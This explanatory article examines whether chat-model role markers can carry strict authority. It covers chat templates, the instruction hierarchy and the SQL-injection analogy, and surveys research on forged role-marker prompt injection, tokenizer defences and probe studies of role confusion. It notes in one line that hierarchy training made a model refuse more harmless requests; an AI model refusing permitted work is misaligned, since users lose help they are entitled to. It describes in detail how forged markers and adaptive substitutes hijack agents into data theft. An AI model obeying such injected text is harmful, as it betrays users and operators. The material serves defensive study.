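# Whether Learned Role Markers Can Carry Strict Meaning in Neural Networks

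## What is a role marker, and what would a strict meaning be?

A role marker is a token, or a short run of tokens, that opens or closes a stretch of text in a chat model's input and indicates the text's source. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, which are neural networks that take a sequence of tokens (numbered words and pieces of words) and compute a probability for every possible next token. A model used by a company may receive the company's standing instructions, a customer's request, a web page and its own earlier reasoning. All of this reaches the network as one sequence, so software inserts role markers to separate the sources. The usual roles are system, user, assistant, reasoning and tool output.

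Developers also want role markers to determine how much authority each piece of text has. The company's instructions should outrank the customer's, and the model should not follow instructions from a web page at all. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model follows text from a low-authority source as an instruction, and the problem has grown more serious as people connect models to email accounts and private files. This raises the question of whether training can give a role marker a strict meaning, one whose stated effect holds for every possible input. The alternative is a statistical meaning, an association learned from data that makes the effect likely but that other cues can outweigh.

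### One conversation, from messages to probabilities

Suppose a city library runs a small agent, a model that can call other programs (tools) as well as write replies. The system text tells the model to answer visitors' questions and to send email only when a visitor asks. A visitor asks when the library closes on Saturday, and the model calls a tool that fetches the opening-hours page. The page lists the Saturday closing time as four o'clock, but near the bottom someone has added a sentence asking AI systems to email the visitor's conversation to an outside address. The model should reply that the library closes at four and send no email.

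The library's software first stores this conversation as a list of messages, each with a role field and a content field. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, states that the application, not the model, always sets the role field. The role is exact at this stage because everything on the web page goes into the content field of a message whose role field is set to "tool".

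The network takes a single sequence of tokens as input, so a fixed format called a chat template joins all the messages and markers into one. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running open models, stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. For many models, the template therefore ends with the marker that opens an assistant message. Without that marker, the model may continue the visitor's question instead of answering it.

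*Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026) describes how software first encodes the text of each message with the ordinary vocabulary, then joins the pieces with reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries set aside for the template. In GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a system message opens with three tokens: a reserved start token (number 200264), the word "system" (17360) and a reserved separator (200266). If someone types the same characters and the software encodes them as ordinary text, they become thirteen tokens, which include neither reserved token. The word "system" is number 17360 in both cases, so the part of the marker that names the role is an ordinary word, and only the tokens around it are reserved.

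Each token number then selects a row from a table learned in training. This row is the token's embedding vector, which holds thousands of numbers in a large model. "Saturday" selects the same row whether it appears in the visitor's question or on the web page, so the vector that enters the first layer doesn't depend on the word's role.

The layers change that. At every position, each layer computes a new vector from the vectors of the layer before, and these vectors are the model's hidden states. Information moves between positions through attention. For the token at position *i*, an attention head gives a score *s*ᵢⱼ to each position *j* up to *i*, converts the scores into weights *a*ᵢⱼ, and adds up vectors *v*ⱼ that it computes from those positions:

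*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ)  and  outputᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

The weights are positive and sum to 1. "Saturday" on the web page can get its role from the tool marker if some head puts a large weight on that marker. But the marker's term is only one in the sum, along with a term for every other word before "Saturday". The formula handles all these terms the same way, so training has to set the marker's term apart by adjusting the parameters from which the model computes scores and vectors.

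After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into one score per vocabulary entry, and the same exponential formula converts these scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, appends it and runs the network again. The chosen tokens may give the visitor the closing time, or they may spell out a call to the email tool, in which case software outside the model reads the call and sends the email.

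### How the markers got their meaning

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces roles back to a formatting trick from around 2020. A model of the GPT-3 era, given the question "What is 1+1?", might respond with "What is 2+2?", because it was just continuing the text. People avoided this by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. This worked because the model's training data contained plenty of dialogue, where a question is followed by an answer. The labels had a purely statistical meaning, inherited from ordinary writing, and anyone could type them anywhere.

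With ChatGPT, released in 2022, users no longer wrote the labels themselves. When OpenAI opened the model to developers in early March 2023, it also published the underlying format, Chat Markup Language or ChatML (Rickard, 2023, *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*). Each ChatML message has a header naming the speaker, and reserved tokens mark where the message starts and ends. OpenAI wrote in its ChatML notes that showing the model the source of each piece of text gave "an opportunity to mitigate and eventually solve injections". But the system marker did not yet have much authority. According to the same notes, OpenAI had so far trained on only a few system messages, user examples influenced the models much more, and a developer whose system message had no effect could try moving the instructions into a user message.

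The tool role was added later to hold the results of simple function calls, and it became the channel through which agents receive everything from outside. The reasoning role, also a later addition, gave models a scratchpad, because it is hard to use a single training reward to encourage both short, clean final answers and useful reasoning that tries dead ends and backtracks. According to Ye and colleagues, each addition met an immediate engineering need and nobody planned the system as a whole.

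The formats never converged either. Different model families write the same role with entirely different token sequences, so *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an experiment on relabelling text from one role to another, had to record the marker tokens for each model separately. Even the set of roles varies. The template for Google's Gemma 2 has no system role, so *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) ran its Gemma conversations without a system prompt but gave one to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

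Hugging Face's guide compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models that developers made from the same base model, a network trained only to continue text. Mistral encloses user messages in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr has separate markers for user and assistant. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Since the base model is identical, the difference in which markers they need must come from fine-tuning, the later training in which a model learns from conversations formatted in its template. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes role markers as structural delimiters that a model learns to parse, and denies that training gives them semantic meaning. That distinction seems thin, because parsing a marker here means computing something different because of it, and training produces that difference too.

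### The instruction hierarchy

By 2024 it was clear that models could tell a conversation's turns apart and still follow instructions from the wrong one. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) blamed this on the lack of privilege levels. They borrowed the idea from operating systems, where the core runs in "kernel mode" with access to everything and ordinary programs run with fewer rights. Language models, they argued, execute every instruction as if it were in kernel mode, including one from a stranger's web page. They proposed ranking messages by privilege, with system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and finally tool outputs.

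The ranking does not mean that a model should ignore everything below the top. If the system message sets up a car-sales assistant and the user asks for replies in Spanish, the model should comply, because the request fits the higher instruction. If the user tells it to become a gardening helper, it should not. Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, built training data for both cases and used it to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo:

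- For instructions that fit, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to respond as it would have to the whole request. They called this context synthesis.
- For instructions that conflict, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given had it never seen the lower instruction. They called this context ignorance. To get hard examples for web browsing, they trained a second model by reinforcement learning to write injections into search results.

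They treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore, which they acknowledged was a simplification. They also left some attack types out of training to see whether the ranking would generalise. Compared with a similar model trained without the hierarchy data, the model was up to 63% more robust on the main tests and up to 34% more robust on the attack types left out. Just describing the hierarchy in a system message worked far less well. The trained model also refused harmless requests more often on two adversarial tests for excess caution.

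Wallace and colleagues took the generalisation results to suggest that the model had "learned to internalize" the hierarchy, but they closed more cautiously, saying that the models were likely still vulnerable to powerful attacks. The cautious statement fits the evidence better. Success on new kinds of attack shows that the model learned more than a list of known tricks, but it is little evidence of how the model handles untested inputs. The operating-system analogy is also incomplete, because a processor checks the running program's privilege level and blocks forbidden instructions. Wallace and colleagues adopted the ranking but relied on training examples to enforce it.

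OpenAI's current rules have the same structure with more levels. The *Model Spec* places its own unbreakable rules at the top, followed by system, developer and user messages, then default guidelines. Assistant and tool messages have no authority of their own, and neither does quoted text inside a user message. But when a visitor pastes a web page into the chat, the page falls under the user marker, and no marker separates its words from the visitor's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the model "is instructed to prioritize" the letter and spirit of higher-authority instructions. This describes intended behaviour, and the company concedes in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully match it.

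### What a parameterised query guarantees

Databases once had a very similar problem, called SQL injection, and solved it. Many websites write database commands in a language called SQL. If a site builds a command by inserting a customer's typed name directly into the command text, an attacker can type SQL into the name field and the database will run it. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the developer writes the whole command in advance with a placeholder for the name, and passes the name to the database separately.

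The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a web security organisation, describes an attacker who enters a user name followed by a fragment of SQL that would make the search condition always true. With a parameterised query, the database looks for a customer whose name is literally that entire string. The separation between command and input holds "regardless of what user input is supplied". The guarantee covers all strings: for every string *s*, the query returns the rows whose name field equals *s*, and does nothing else. Because the database has already fixed the structure of the command and never reads *s* as part of it, we can establish the guarantee without surveying past attacks.

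The guarantee is only that data will not be converted into a command, and it is possible partly because it is so narrow. It assumes that the database software has no relevant bug. It covers only values. OWASP points out that table names and sort orders cannot go through a placeholder and need other protection. The guarantee also does not stop someone from entering another customer's valid name.

OpenAI's ChatML notes warned in 2023 that a conversation written as one raw string allows injections "similar to SQL injections". *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls this comparison dangerous. A database treats data and instructions differently at every step, but according to David C, a language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction underneath, so prompt injection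 may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

OpenAI and David C are talking about different stages of the process. OpenAI's comparison works for the template, where software can keep a visitor's text from becoming a reserved token, much as a placeholder keeps a name from becoming SQL. David C's objection is about the next stage, where the network mixes the marker with everything else in the sequence. A marker could be strict at one stage and loose at another, so "strict meaning" needs a separate definition for each.

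### Three senses of "strict"

1. **Unforgeable marker.** Only trusted software can place the marker in the sequence.

2. **Faithful role representation.** The model's internal role signal depends on the true marker alone.

3. **Guaranteed effect.** The marker's rule about behaviour holds whatever the marked text says.

Whether a marker is unforgeable depends on the software around the model. The developer Simon Willison uses the example of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model whose assistant marker is a single token with the reserved number 32001. If untrusted text contains the same characters, the software should encode them as several ordinary tokens instead. Willison adds that many implementations get this wrong, and *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) finds marker tokens that a common protective setting misses. Even an unforgeable marker would show only who placed it, not who wrote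 the text that follows, because the *Model Spec* lets developers submit "assistant" messages that no assistant wrote.

Faithful role representation is a property of hidden states, which researchers can study with linear probes and steering. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property such as role from weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state. Ye and colleagues trained theirs on identical snippets of neutral text wrapped in each role's markers in turn, so that only the marker's effect could distinguish the copies. A probe can show that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers use steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states, such as one that points from "tool" towards "user", and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If the role signal were faithful, no rewording of the web page could change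 it.

The guaranteed effect is the one that resembles the database promise, and it takes the same logical form. Let *c* be the rest of the conversation, *x* the text between the tool markers, and *R* a rule about behaviour, such as "send no email unless the visitor asked for one". Then the marker has a guaranteed effect if

for every *c* and every *x*, the probability that the model breaks *R* is 0.

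A probability of exactly zero is hard to get from a language model, because the exponential formula gives every token some positive probability. Software can remove the improbable tokens before choosing one. Alternatively, a designer could require only that the probability of breaking *R* stay below some tiny number for every *x*. This weaker requirement still covers the texts an attacker would choose, which is most of what one wants from a guarantee.

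*R* must let the web page influence the reply, since the closing time has to come from the page. The library's model is useful only because it acts on what the page means, whereas a database can store a name without acting on its meaning. The right behaviour also varies with the conversation. A user may ask the model to follow the instructions on a certain page, and the *Model Spec* allows that kind of delegation, so a rule like "ignore all commands in tool output" is sometimes wrong. *R* therefore has to refer to *c* as well as to the marker.

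The library agent shows that a marker can be strict in one sense but not another. If the agent's software encodes everything on the web page as ordinary text, the marker is unforgeable. But the planted sentence contains no marker. It is plain English, written the way a visitor might write, and it may still produce hidden states that a probe scores as "user". The role representation would then be unfaithful. A probe could also correctly score every word of the sentence as "tool" and the model could still send the email, in which case the representation would be faithful but the effect would not be guaranteed. Removing the email tool would make the rule about email hold for every possible page, even if the hidden states had all the roles wrong, but that guarantee would not depend on the marker.

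### Why 99.9 percent is still statistical

Suppose the library's model ignores planted instructions 99.9% of the time in testing. That figure is an average over pages that testers drew from some collection *D*. The guaranteed effect must hold for every page, including those no tester thought of, so even a score of 100% on a sample would not establish it.

Scale is one reason a strict meaning matters. If each attack has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, a thousand attacks have about a 63% chance of at least one success, and a service that reads a million malicious pages should expect roughly a thousand failures. But assuming independence understates the risk. If the software always picks the most probable token, a given page in a given conversation either always works or never does, so "99.9%" reliability means that one test page in a thousand works every time. An attacker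 who finds such a page can reuse it against every copy of the same model in the same setting.

Attackers also do not draw their pages from *D*. Ye and colleagues cite tests on leading models of late 2025 in which skilled people who could revise their attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The same models scored almost perfectly on standard prompt-injection benchmarks, so a model's average benchmark result can evidently be very far from its worst case. Newer models do better. In a May 2026 test they also cite, a set of automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% of the time against GPT-5.4, though Ye and colleagues expect people who adapt their attacks to succeed more often.

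The statistical meaning is good enough for many uses, where mistakes do little harm, are easy to notice and aren't worth an attacker's time. If a translation tool occasionally obeys a sentence it should have translated, the reader notices and tries again, and nobody gains much by causing the mistake. The library agent with an email tool is riskier because a stranger can edit the page as often as they like, the visitor may never learn of the email, and nobody can recall it once it has been sent. David C advises that systems whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

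## What happens when someone forges a role marker?

Suppose the library's opening-hours page ends with text that imitates the end of a tool message and the start of a visitor's message, followed by a request to email the conversation to an outside address. In a second conversation, the page is harmless and the visitor makes that request themselves. The model should refuse the forged request and send the email when the visitor asks for it. If the software turns both conversations into the same sequence of tokens, no model can do both.

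To prove this, let *T* be the procedure that turns a conversation into tokens, *h* the honest conversation and *g* the forged one. If *T*(*h*) = *T*(*g*), then *f*(*T*(*h*)) = *f*(*T*(*g*)) for every function *f*, including a network that outputs probabilities. So a model that sends the email with probability *p* in one conversation sends it with probability *p* in the other. It wrongly refuses the visitor with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly obeys the page with probability *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so training can lower one only by raising the other. The limit is not specific to neural networks, since a person who saw only the tokens would face it too.

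### How reserved tokens avoid this, and how settings undo it

The argument holds only if the two sequences are identical, and reserved tokens can make them differ. If the software encodes the web page using only the ordinary vocabulary, the forged marker contains no reserved token, and a simple program could tell the two sequences apart by checking for one. So there is a function that handles both conversations correctly, though training may not produce it.

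Common software often undoes this protection by default. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation lists "making sure they are not split" among the things its tokenizers, the programs that convert text into tokens, do with special tokens. This is convenient for a developer who types a template by hand, but it also means that when a web page contains the characters of a marker, the tokenizer turns them into the real reserved token. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that this behavior creates security vulnerabilities. Since August 2023, Hugging Face's library has had a setting, `split_special_tokens`, that encodes such characters as ordinary text.

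The software has to encode trusted and untrusted text separately. If it joins the whole conversation into one string before encoding it, the genuine and forged markers are identical characters, and no setting can make the encoder treat them differently.

### What a forged template adds to an attack

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much forged markers strengthen an ordinary prompt injection. They placed malicious instructions in tool results, first as plain text and then wrapped in imitation system and user markers from the target model's own template. One of their benchmarks, AgentDojo, gives agents multi-step tasks such as banking and travel booking, and counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the injected task. The forged markers raised the average attack success rate on AgentDojo from 5.18% to 32.05% across six open models. For OpenAI's open model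 GPT-oss-120b, the rate rose from 0.3% to 51.4%. For Grok-2, whose template has only a light separator between roles, it rose less, from 6.1% to 19.3%.

The attack also worked on some models whose templates are secret. Wrapping the instruction in GPT-oss markers raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%.

These results don't show whether forgery works because of the marker's recognisable text or because of the reserved token it may also have, if the tokenizer allows it. Chang and colleagues found that markers with a tenth of their characters altered still succeeded more often than plain injection, which suggests that the text matters. But when they rewrote the markers in look-alike Unicode characters, success on Qwen-3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate as plain injection. Both edits changed the text and the tokens, so neither separates their effects.

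In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether forged markers work because of their reserved tokens or their tag-like syntax. They had built a program that searches for effective forged templates, and had used it to find 70 vulnerabilities in a test of 942 commercial agents. To see why the attack worked, they took cases where it succeeded on the small open model Qwen3-8B and plain injection failed, and altered the markers. Splitting each marker into single characters lowered the probability of the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%, while removing the brackets cut it to 0.05%. They concluded that the model responds to tag-like syntax and does not depend on particular reserved tokens. If that were true in general, reserved tokens would offer little protection, since an imitation in ordinary characters would work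 just as well.

### The same text with different tokens

The September 2026 paper *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, by Yan Zhan and colleagues, reached a different answer for most models. They compared prompts that decode to exactly the same text and differ only in their tokens:

- In the reserved version, the forged markers reach the model as reserved tokens.
- In the split version, the same characters reach the model as ordinary word pieces.
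- In the matched version, the markers keep their reserved tokens, but ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result are in smaller pieces, so that the prompt has as many tokens as the split version.

The matched version is there because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, which might disturb the model by themselves. Zhan and colleagues defined the identity gap as

Δ = ASR(matched) − ASR(split),

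where ASR is the attack success rate. Both versions have the same text and the same number of tokens, so Δ measures what the reserved tokens are worth to the attacker.

The forged block closed the tool message, opened a system message with the attacker's instruction, and reopened a user message. The test cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives an agent one poisoned tool result and checks whether it calls the attacker's tool. That tool does damage in "direct harm" cases and sends out the user's data in "data stealing" cases. Zhan and colleagues ran 400 cases of each type three to five times, and counted a gap as established only if it was statistically significant in every run. The table gives success rates in percent and the gap in percentage points. "Plain labels" means the same injection with role names written as ordinary words.

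| Model | Attack | Plain labels | Split | Matched | Reserved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
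| Seed-OSS-36B | data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |

On three of the four model families, the reserved tokens made a difference of 39 to 66 points. Almost none of this came from the extra tokens, since the matched version stayed within 1.7 points of the reserved one. On Llama-3.1, the split markers did worse than plain labels, so an attacker facing a correct tokenizer would do better to leave the markers out.

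The gap also appeared in AgentDojo's longer tasks, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for the larger Qwen3-32B. All these figures come from open models because the experiment requires control over the token numbers, and many hosted services accept only text.

The reserved tokens seem to mark a new turn more than a particular speaker. When Zhan and colleagues replaced the role word "system" with "user" in the forged block, the gap changed by less than 3 points on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3-8B. This fits how templates work, since the role word is usually an ordinary token that anyone can type. On GLM-4.5, however, the direct-harm gap was 25 points smaller with "user", mainly because the split user marker was a much more effective attack than the split system marker.

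### Why Qwen3-8B differs

On Qwen3-8B, the forgery's success depended mostly on the marker's text. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowered the success rate by 39 points, compared with less than 10 points on every other model. Qwen3-8B also writes out its reasoning before it acts. Suppressing this reasoning lowered the split version's success in direct-harm cases from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the success of the versions with reserved tokens rose slightly. This widened the gap between the split and reserved versions from 8.1 to 49.8 points.

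Qwen3-8B acts on a reserved marker with or without reasoning, but often needs reasoning to treat the marker's text as a new turn. Reasoning therefore made this cruder forgery more likely to work, although one might expect it to make a model more cautious about a suspicious web page.

This also bears on the disagreement with Deng and colleagues, who tested only Qwen3-8B. When Zhan and colleagues split markers into single characters on the same model, as in the earlier test, the attack success rate fell by 54 percentage points. They attribute the difference to the measurement. Deng and colleagues reported the probability of a target tool call, and their sample contained only cases where the attack already worked. To reproduce this, Zhan and colleagues supplied the opening of a tool call and measured which tool the model would name. The probability of the attacker's tool fell from 99.998% to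 99.860% on Qwen3-8B, close to the original result, but from 95.52% to 55.72% on Llama-3.1. This kind of measurement doesn't test whether the model would have called any tool at all, so it can stay near 100% while real attacks fail.

The explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Deng and colleagues describe their quantity as the probability of generating the tool-call token, which may differ from the reconstruction. They also used an optimised template, and results depend on the template. In one of the alternative forged blocks that Zhan and colleagues tried, a fake assistant message comes before the request. This block succeeded about 94% of the time on Qwen3-8B with or without reserved tokens, so splitting the markers may make no difference for a strong enough forgery on this model. But the results from the other three families contradict the claim that reserved tokens don't matter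 in general.

### The authority is in the vector

The network receives only a token's embedding vector, so Zhan and colleagues also took all 510 direct-harm cases and replaced only the vector at each forged marker, leaving the reserved sequence unchanged.

On Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with the true marker vector and 98.4% with the vector of the nearest ordinary token, so the ordinary token's vector worked just as well. The vector of an unrelated reserved token, which introduces built-in tool calls, gave 96.1%. The average of the vectors for the marker's word pieces gave 58.4%.

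On Qwen3-8B, the marker's true vector gave 84.1%. Another reserved token's vector gave slightly more, 86.9%, while the nearest ordinary token's vector gave 78.2%, the same as splitting the markers. Even the nearest ordinary vector can be far from a marker's, with a cosine similarity of only 0.07 for one of Qwen3-8B's markers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

The learned authority therefore belongs to a region of vector space, not to a token number. On Llama-3.1, this region includes ordinary vocabulary. On both models, it includes a reserved token with a different function, so neither network has learned to keep its own special tokens apart in this respect. A strict meaning would require that only the true marker have this effect, which training evidently did not achieve.

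The preference for reserved markers seems to come from chat training. Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that no base model clearly preferred the reserved markers. Because base models do not reliably end their turns, the researchers did not count successful attacks. They instead compared the model's scores for the attacker's tool and the user's tool, before conversion to probabilities, and then took the difference between the matched and split versions. After tuning, this difference rose from 0.15 to 7.82 for Qwen3-1.7B, from −0.46 to 0.68 for Qwen3-8B, and from −2.60 to 0.33 for Seed-OSS-36B.

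Zhan and colleagues suggest that reserved markers appear in this training only at genuine turn boundaries, so their vectors come to signal that a new turn with instructions has begun. The account fits the evidence, although three pairs from two model families are a small sample. It would also explain the loose boundary, because if training never shows the network a similar vector where it should have no authority, no example penalises the network for responding to it.

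### Gaps in the tokenizer defence

The `split_special_tokens` setting affects only the tokens that a model's configuration file declares "special". Many developers declare role markers this way but not the tokens that enclose tool calls and tool results. Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face with usable templates. These models share 67 tokenizer configurations. In 33 of those configurations, used by 255 models, the setting leaves at least one tool or reasoning token intact. In these models, an attacker can still use real reserved tokens to forge the boundary of a tool result.

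On the four models tested, forgeries built only from these unprotected tokens had identity gaps of 9.4 to 19.9 points. Their success rates were 18 to 51 points lower than those of a forged system message. Llama-3.1 and GPT-oss have no unprotected tokens of this kind.

Calling the tokenizer's inner encoding routine directly skips the step that matches special tokens, but it also damages ordinary text. It drops leading spaces, discards some accents and returns nothing for emoji. A developer could miss these errors because the call works on the marker strings they would naturally test. Zhan and colleagues recommend an encoder that removes only the matching step for untrusted text and keeps the rest of the normal processing. It changed no tokens in 545 harmless AgentDojo tool results.

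In most vocabularies, the reserved token numbers lie above the range that ordinary encoding can produce, so the recommended encoder can never turn untrusted text into a reserved token. Kimi-K2, an open model, has five tool tokens inside the ordinary range, so it needs an encoder that explicitly excludes them. In both cases, the marker is strictly unforgeable without any training, provided the software knows which parts of the prompt are untrusted.

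Defences that edit the text instead of the tokens are less reliable. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) examines Handlebars, a popular tool for filling slots in text templates. By default, Handlebars replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages, including angle brackets. This breaks role markers that depend on angle brackets but doesn't affect labels that use colons or Markdown headings. Against GPT-4o mini, the replacement lowered the success rate of Llama-3-style forgeries from 56% to 12%, but forgeries with colon labels succeeded every time, with or without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost all the attacks in both conditions, so vulnerability to forged labels also differs greatly between models.

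### When the attacker adapts

The better encoder stops an attacker from producing reserved tokens, but the attacker can still look for ordinary tokens that have the same effect. Zhan and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attack. For each model, they generated 115 to 133 substitute markers containing no reserved tokens, picked the one that worked best on one set of cases, and measured how well it worked on another.

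Six simple respellings, chosen in advance, did poorly against most models. On Llama-3.1, the best of them succeeded in 52.8% of direct-harm cases, compared with 98.0% for the undefended attack. The search found a substitute that succeeded in 92.2%. Across the four models, the best substitute's success rate was 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points below that of the undefended attack. The best substitute on Qwen3-8B was a slightly altered spelling of the marker. On the other three models, it was an ordinary token whose vector lies near the marker's, though on Llama-3.1 that token was only the fourteenth-nearest. Edelman and colleagues have also fooled current models with imitation markers that use no reserved tokens.

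The Llama-3.1 substitute looks nothing like a role marker, so a filter that looks for marker-like strings would miss it. Blocking that token would not help much, because the attacker could switch to another neighbour. It would also affect harmless text, where the token appears as an ordinary vocabulary entry.

Every forged sequence in the defended test differed from a genuine one at each marker, so the identical-sequence argument does not explain these failures. A program of a few lines could have told the sequences apart without error. Llama-3.1 received the same information in its input but still called the attacker's tool in more than 90% of cases.

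## How does a language model decide who is speaking?

Agents sometimes obey injections that contain no marker, like the sentence planted on the library's opening-hours page. Ye and colleagues argue that this happens because models infer a text's role mostly from how it sounds, and the marker is only one cue among several. They use the term "role confusion" for the resulting error, in which the model treats text as if it came from a role other than its marked one.

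A model can resist an injection in two ways, so counting refusals can't show whether it has this problem. It may represent the web page as tool output and ignore any command on it, however the attacker phrases the command. Or it may recognise a kind of request that training taught it to refuse, such as uploading a file of passwords. Ye and colleagues call the first role perception and the second attack memorisation. They took the distinction from *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025), in which Wang, Jiang and colleagues asked whether defences teach models to tell roles apart or only to memorise known triggers. Both produce a refusal when the attack is familiar, but only role perception should work against an unfamiliar one. To tell the two apart, Ye and colleagues looked at hidden states.

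### Isolating the effect of a marker

Training a role probe on real chats would fail because role markers and writing style occur together there. User messages have user markers and tend to be questions or requests, while reasoning has reasoning markers and reads like working notes. A probe could reach high accuracy by detecting questions without using the markers. If it then gave a question on a web page a high "user" score, the score would show only that the text is phrased like a question.

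Ye and colleagues avoided this by keeping the words the same across roles. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from two large collections of web text, made five copies of each passage, and wrapped each copy in the markers of a different role. This gave about 1,250 sequences, or 1.28 million tokens.

In many templates, the final answer follows the model's reasoning inside the assistant message, so a probe could learn to recognise answers by how late they come. As a separate control for position, the researchers put random filler of varying length in the reasoning part before each answer, added matching filler at the start of the other roles' sequences, and discarded the filler's hidden states.

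They then trained a probe for each layer. For a hidden state *h*, the probability that the probe gives to role *r* is

P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σ_q exp(*w*_q · *h* + *b*_q)

where *w*ᵣ is a list of learned weights, *w*ᵣ · *h* is the weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, and *b*ᵣ is a learned constant. The sum in the denominator runs over all the roles, so a token's user score, reasoning score and so on add up to 1. The researchers accepted a probe only if it classified new web text accurately and also identified the roles in real conversations, which it had never seen in training.

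### One conversation under three sets of markers

Ye and colleagues first tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on a two-turn chat about growing tomatoes. They ran the chat through the model with the correct markers, then with no markers, and then with everything inside a single pair of user markers. The table gives the average score, in percent, that each type of text received for its original role.

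| Markers | Reasoning text: reasoning score | User text: user score | Assistant text: assistant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85 | 74 | 96 |
| None | 83 | 75 | 92 |
| All user | 85 | 82 | 92 |

In the middle row, removing the markers barely changed the probe's scores. This is unexpected because the probe had learned only from the effect of markers, so its scores should have fallen to chance. The result means that reasoning-like writing changes the hidden states in much the same way as a reasoning marker does. In the bottom row, the marker and the style disagree, and the scores follow the style. The reasoning text had a user score of only 2%, although it was marked as user text.

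The probe's high score in the top row doesn't confirm that it can still detect a marker in a real conversation. In a correctly marked chat the marker and the style agree, and the middle row shows that style alone is enough for a high score. The probe was trained on single messages, each with one passage in one role, and a conversation is less uniform. A stronger check would place neutral web text under different markers in the middle of a chat.

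The bottom row also has a harmless interpretation. People paste transcripts into chats, and a hidden state that represents "this passage is a model's reasoning" would be accurate. This becomes a security problem only if the model then acts on the pasted reasoning as if it were its own.

### Four models

To test whether the result held beyond one chat and one model, Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations from two public collections. They kept the human messages and had each model write its own replies, so the assistant text would be in that model's usual style. Then they wrapped whole conversations in tool markers, which is the situation an agent faces when a web page contains text that sounds like a user. The table shows average scores from the middle layers, in percent.

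| Model | User text in user markers: user score | User text in tool markers: user score | User text in tool markers: tool score | Assistant text in tool markers: assistant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 | 85.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 | 93.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 | 90.4 |

If these scores depended only on the marker, user text in tool markers would have a user score near 0% and a tool score near 100%. The marker had some effect, since the same text in user markers had tool scores of 0 to 5.3%. But this effect was small compared with the effect of style, and it did not grow in the later layers. So in all four models, the role signal these probes measure is not faithful, because it does not depend on the true marker alone.

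The four models tested have roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and two come from OpenAI. Nobody outside the large laboratories can run the same test on the biggest closed models. The most striking results come from gpt-oss-20b, the model best suited to the method. Ye and colleagues note in their write-up that it separates all the roles unusually cleanly, and that fewer models have a reasoning role that a linear probe can pick out.

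### Position and the system role

For the system role, position competes with the markers as a cue. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly marked, at token 100. Unmarked text at the beginning had system scores approaching 100%, and scores fell almost steadily with distance from the start. The system prompt averaged 5%, about the same as the unmarked text just before it. Even when the system prompt came first, its score dropped quickly over successive tokens.

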